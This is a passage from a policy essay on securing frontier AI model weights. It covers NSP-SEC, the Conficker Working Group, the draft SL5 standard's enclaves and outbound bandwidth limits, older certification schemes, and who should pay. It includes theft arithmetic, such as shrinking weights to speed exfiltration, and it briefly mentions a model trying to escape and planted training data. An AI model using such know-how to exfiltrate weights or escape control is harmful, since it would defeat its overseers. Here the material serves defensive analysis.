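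Outsiders had no way to judge how well NSP-SEC worked, because even its membership list was secret. Fortaine (2010), in *NSP-SEC*, complained that a selected group of equipment makers and large providers was practising security through obscurity. Streiner replied that people with sensitive information about an attack need to know that whoever receives it will act on it and keep it confidential, which an open forum cannot offer. The reply is convincing for attacks in progress, where secrecy lasts only until the engineers have responded. But Kristoff (2010), in *NSP-SEC*, admitted that there had been a small number of leaks.

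The list also depended on a few volunteers. Fraizer (2025), in *New c-nsp, j-nsp, a-nsp, etc mailing lists*, quotes Greene as saying that it closed because many members were retiring and nobody had time to run it. Newer groups, including one within FIRST, have taken over the work.

AI developers' security staff could use a similar list during an attack that affects several companies. Vouching is a weaker safeguard against spies, because colleagues may trust an engineer without knowing that a foreign intelligence service has recruited that person. A state might spend ten years building up somebody's career, which criminals who flood websites rarely do. Members of an AI list could safely share an attacker's internet addresses, but they should not post details of how their own companies store weights.

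### The Conficker Working Group

The best-documented closed group formed in early 2009 to fight Conficker, a worm that had begun to infect Windows computers the previous November. Microsoft had released a patch four weeks before the worm appeared, but millions of users had not installed it. Every day, the worm used a formula to generate 250 domain names, and infected machines checked those domains for new instructions. Its author could take control of the machines by registering just one of them. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could predict the names and register them first.

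This took far more cooperation than any one company could arrange. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the Department of Homeland Security, lists 30 member organisations, including Microsoft, rival antivirus companies such as Symantec, McAfee and Kaspersky, the companies that run .com and .org, and ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names. Most of the core members already knew each other. ICANN waived its registration fees, which nobody had asked it to do before, and the Chinese authorities blocked the affected .cn domains. Georgia Tech stored the data because competitors accepted it as neutral. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every domain the worm would try for the next ten days.

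The worm's author responded with a version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 national and other registries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. ICANN contacted the national registries, nearly all of them agreed to help, and the worm received no update on 1 April.

Other parts of the effort went badly. In March the group failed to register two or three domains (the report gives both numbers), and more machines upgraded to the new version. Missing even one domain was serious because machines with the older versions tried every name on the day's list. Machines with the new version each tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single missed domain would have reached about one in a hundred of them that day. But they could also pass updates directly to each other, which registering domains could not prevent. In April the worm's author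 used this route to install fake antivirus software. A year after the worm appeared, at least five million computers still carried the older versions, and one member called the cleanup an "absolute failure".

Members blamed some of these problems on how they had organised themselves. They were volunteers, and many did the work on nights and weekends. "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", one recalled, and several thought that two or three paid staff would have caught some of the mistakes. A researcher who joined late said "nobody invited us". Staff from US-CERT, the government's response centre, did not get onto the mailing list until mid-March. By late March the list had at least 300 subscribers, too many to make decisions, and the group had split into smaller teams. Members also complained that they gave the government information and got little back, and that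 officials presented their research in classified briefings without crediting them.

The group answered to nobody outside its own membership. Its members shut down websites on their own judgement, including a few legitimate ones, which they restored after the owners complained. Mueller, Schmidt and Kuerbis, in *Internet Security and Networked Governance in International Relations*, use the case as an example of voluntary governance without an overarching authority. The lack of such an authority let the group act quickly across dozens of countries. The Rendon Group based its account on interviews with 15 members, and core members reviewed the draft and helped write the recommendations, so the owners of those websites had no say in it. Nobody knows what the malware's author had planned, so it is also impossible to tell whether the group prevented a much worse attack.

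### The SL5 Task Force

The Conficker group could fight the worm after it had spread because infected machines kept contacting domains that the group's members controlled. A stolen copy of a model needs no such contact, so defenders have to do nearly all their work before a theft.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, has been working since March 2025 to give frontier developers the option of reaching SL5, RAND's highest level of protection, by 2028 or 2029. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who leads it with Phil Reiner, said it had about 40 people (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). Its technical track now has about 100 members, including engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. It also has an executive track of security leaders who advise on direction. The first draft of its standard appeared in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart,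 Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

Unlike NSP-SEC, the Task Force publishes its results and invites criticism. This seems consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, since a design that could stop a leading state should still work after that state has read it.

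The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It adds to NIST's catalogue of security controls, so companies that already use the catalogue can see what is new. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The main intended user is a developer whose models can do most of its AI research. Such a developer could earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, and could therefore afford to disconnect it from the internet. However, models this capable could arrive before the buildings are ready. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2026 that AI might be building its successors within one or two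 years.

The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can link several buildings over encrypted lines, each with two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold the weights and only the software needed to train, run and study the model. Each enclave stays within one building. Staff must test and digitally sign every program before it runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

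When a researcher wants the model to plan and run an experiment, the request goes into the enclave, where the model writes a plan and some code. The plan and code come out as text over a deliberately slow link. The code then runs on a confined machine in the outer network, which has no direct access to the weights.

### How slow the link has to be

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as the final safeguard, since it still works if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. Copying one terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

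| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 TB of weights | Time if the thief first shrinks the file to a quarter | Tokens of text the link can carry each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 31 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 310,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 31,000 |
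| 250 kilobits per second | About a year | 93 days | 7,800 |

A thief can shrink the file by rounding each weight from 16 bits to four, which makes the model somewhat worse but usually still useful. The rounding requires running a program inside the enclave, so the rule about signed code also supports the bandwidth limit. The limit must cover all the enclaves together, or a thief could take part of the file from each.

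The last column, which assumes four bytes per token, shows how the limit constrains research. If each running copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, a one-megabit link can carry the output of about 600 copies. A link slow enough to make the theft take a year can carry the output of fewer than 160. A company with automated researchers might want to run many thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or combining results inside and sending out only a summary. They leave each developer to choose a speed that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the draft lists the right threshold among its open questions.

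Training across several data centres would be harder still. Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly over a network, so any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. A courier can move a terabyte in a day, but large training runs usually exchange data continuously. According to the draft, sites might exchange updates by drive once a day, but training over long distances may prove infeasible.

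### People, rooms and chips

Any sensitive operation on the weights requires two people, including at least one custodian, the highest of five staff tiers. A company can enforce the two-person requirement by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anybody works in the protected rooms.

Staff in every tier fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for an American security clearance. Staff in the top two tiers also go through interviews, as do their references. Staff in the middle tier have to report foreign contacts, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. A company that collects these forms has to protect them too. China's reported use of the files stolen from the Office of Personnel Management shows how much a foreign intelligence service can learn from such records.

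The draft bases its rules for buildings on those for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, normally without windows. Shielding stops radio signals that might reveal what the equipment is doing, staff enter through two interlocking doors, and wireless devices are forbidden. An outside authority approves such rooms in government, but under the draft the company's own security chief approves the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. That seems unlikely, because the company is also under pressure to open the building.

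The draft also calls for chips that protect the weights even from the server the chips are installed in, and that resist physical tampering. Current chips fall short. Their makers generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, as Intel and AMD did in their replies about TEE.fail. Developers would have to negotiate these features with chip makers years in advance, before the designs are final.

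Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and they have not settled how to screen foreign staff or how closely an employer may monitor people in California and Illinois. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a leading state, or reliably detect training data planted to corrupt a model. The draft leaves to a later version measures aimed specifically at a model that tries to escape, though many of the defences against spies would also help against such a model.

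Copying government practice in full would solve some of these problems but create others. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its engineers are not American citizens, and that strict compartments would slow research too much. Few of the industry's engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

### What happened to earlier standards

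A written standard changes little unless somebody checks compliance and somebody else cares about the result. The American government tried to arrange both for computer security. In 1983, a centre within the NSA published the Orange Book, nicknamed for the colour of its cover, which set criteria for rating how securely a system handled secrets. Ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for systems with a mathematically verified design. Government staff evaluated products without charge, and a 1987 policy gave federal agencies five years to bring shared systems up to C2, one of the lower ratings.

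The policy gave vendors a reason to seek a C2 rating, but evaluation was too slow to keep up with product releases. Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in July 1995, about two months after Microsoft had released the next version. The rating applied only to a computer with no network connection, and most customers did not use NT that way. Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s on a system meant to earn A1, the highest rating, but cancelled it in 1990, largely because it expected few buyers.

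The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s. They combined American, Canadian and European schemes so that vendors could have a product evaluated once and sell it in several countries. The vendor describes what the product protects and against whom, then pays a licensed laboratory to check. Critics complained that evaluations still took too long and rewarded paperwork, since laboratories spent much of their time on vendors' documents and had a commercial reason to please them. Windows 2000 passed in October 2002 under a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users. The certificate was accurate for those conditions, but few customers met them. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000. The American scheme later moved to narrower requirements for each type of product, with specified tests.

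Both standards had force mainly because the government bought computers and insisted on evaluated ones. Most customers for AI models have little reason to insist on weight security. A bank is better protected when it buys a well-rated firewall, but it gains little from the security of a chatbot's weights. Government customers are an exception because they have a national interest in the weights as well as a use for the model. If an agency required SL4 for every copy of any model it bought, the developer would also have to protect the copies that serve everyone else.

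The SL5 draft could easily repeat the problem with paperwork, because it has dozens of controls and companies would certify themselves. Trying to steal the weights is a better test. The NIST catalogue already calls for regular attempts to get data out, but lets each organisation decide how often to make them. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked standards for this kind of testing, at the highest level, second for cost-effectiveness, though Irregular could gain business from this recommendation, among others. Evaluators should also certify the building and its procedures rather than each model, because if an evaluation took as long as that of Windows NT, the model might no longer be at the frontier when it ended.

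### What developers promise, and who checks

Developers set their own written security standards in their published safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's scale and recommended about SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons or hacking, and about SL4 for those that could automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework used its own standard for models with "High" capabilities. For more dangerous models, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. Anthropic's ASL-3 also differs from RAND's levels, so a reader cannot easily tell which of the three companies' standards is strongest. None of the three frameworks commits its developer to SL5.

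In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On risk treatment, which includes protection against theft, the median was 21%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. Many promises contained phrases like "as appropriate", and seven of the twelve companies received no credit for internal audits. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with excellent security and a brief document would score badly. But outsiders have little other evidence, as the dispute over RAND's assessment of Anthropic showed.

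California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines make it riskier to ignore a promise, but also riskier to make a precise one, because it is easier to tell when a company has broken a promised limit of one megabit per second than a promise of "appropriate" limits. A law that set the minimum content of frameworks would reduce this problem.

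### Who should pay for SL5

Jeffrey Ladish argues that companies do not have enough incentive to reach SL5 on their own, because those that pay for it will fall behind competitors that don't. In the February 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited RAND's suggestion that the research might last five years. If the guess is right, a company that spent nothing on security could spend 50% more on everything else than an equally rich competitor that paid for SL5. On this view, companies have good commercial reasons to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4, but going on to SL5 mostly protects other people.

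The estimate is rough, as Ladish acknowledged, and the draft standard may lower it by reserving SL5 for the few models a developer judges most dangerous. But much of the burden is lost speed, which does not appear in a security budget. Researchers who wait for somebody to sign their code, or for a courier to bring a drive, fall behind competitors who don't. Deadlines for publishing flaws changed a similar incentive for software vendors, but outsiders have no comparable threat against a company that protects its weights poorly, because publishing its weaknesses would help thieves.

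Government could change these incentives with money. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially, and the experts they consulted ranked partnerships between government and AI companies sixth for importance. Tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, which came eighth, is a good candidate because every developer could use it and none has much reason to pay for it alone. Thiergart proposes linking a company's security level to benefits such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should subsidise some of the world's most valuable companies, so any support should give the government a right to inspect what it paid for.

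The state also has abilities that companies cannot buy. Ladish thinks intelligence agencies have the best attackers, and that only they can show whether a defence would stop another state. Hired testers are not allowed to plant a spy on the staff or secretly tamper with a supplier's product. Governments can also investigate job applicants in ways that employment law forbids companies to, and station armed guards.

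A security standard that was mandatory for every American developer would address the competitive problem more directly, because complying would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. They would still lose ground to foreign companies, though the foreign company most likely to overtake them might be one that had stolen their weights.

Governments have a poor record of protecting their own secrets. Intruders have breached the NSA and the FBI. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property for the F-35 fighter, by Ladish's account, and China obtained many of the designs through less secure contractors. The Pentagon had the motive and the contractual power to demand good security, but that was not enough to protect a project with so many suppliers. Most of the best defenders work for technology companies, which pay more than governments can.

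An agency that vets the staff, guards the building and tests the enclave is also well placed to take control of the model inside. Ladish favours a partnership with government but worries about any government having exclusive control over so powerful a technology. Concentrating frontier work in fewer places would make it easier to guard, but also easier for such an agency to control. The agency that tests the defences should therefore not also decide how the model may be used, and an independent body should oversee both functions.

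A legal requirement to reach SL5 would be premature, because the necessary chips do not exist and nobody has tested the standard. The government can usefully pay for the slow parts now, such as hardware research, sample buildings and trained attackers. The case for requiring SL3 is much stronger, because RAND has described that level in detail, companies have their own commercial reasons to reach it, and the reviews reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it.
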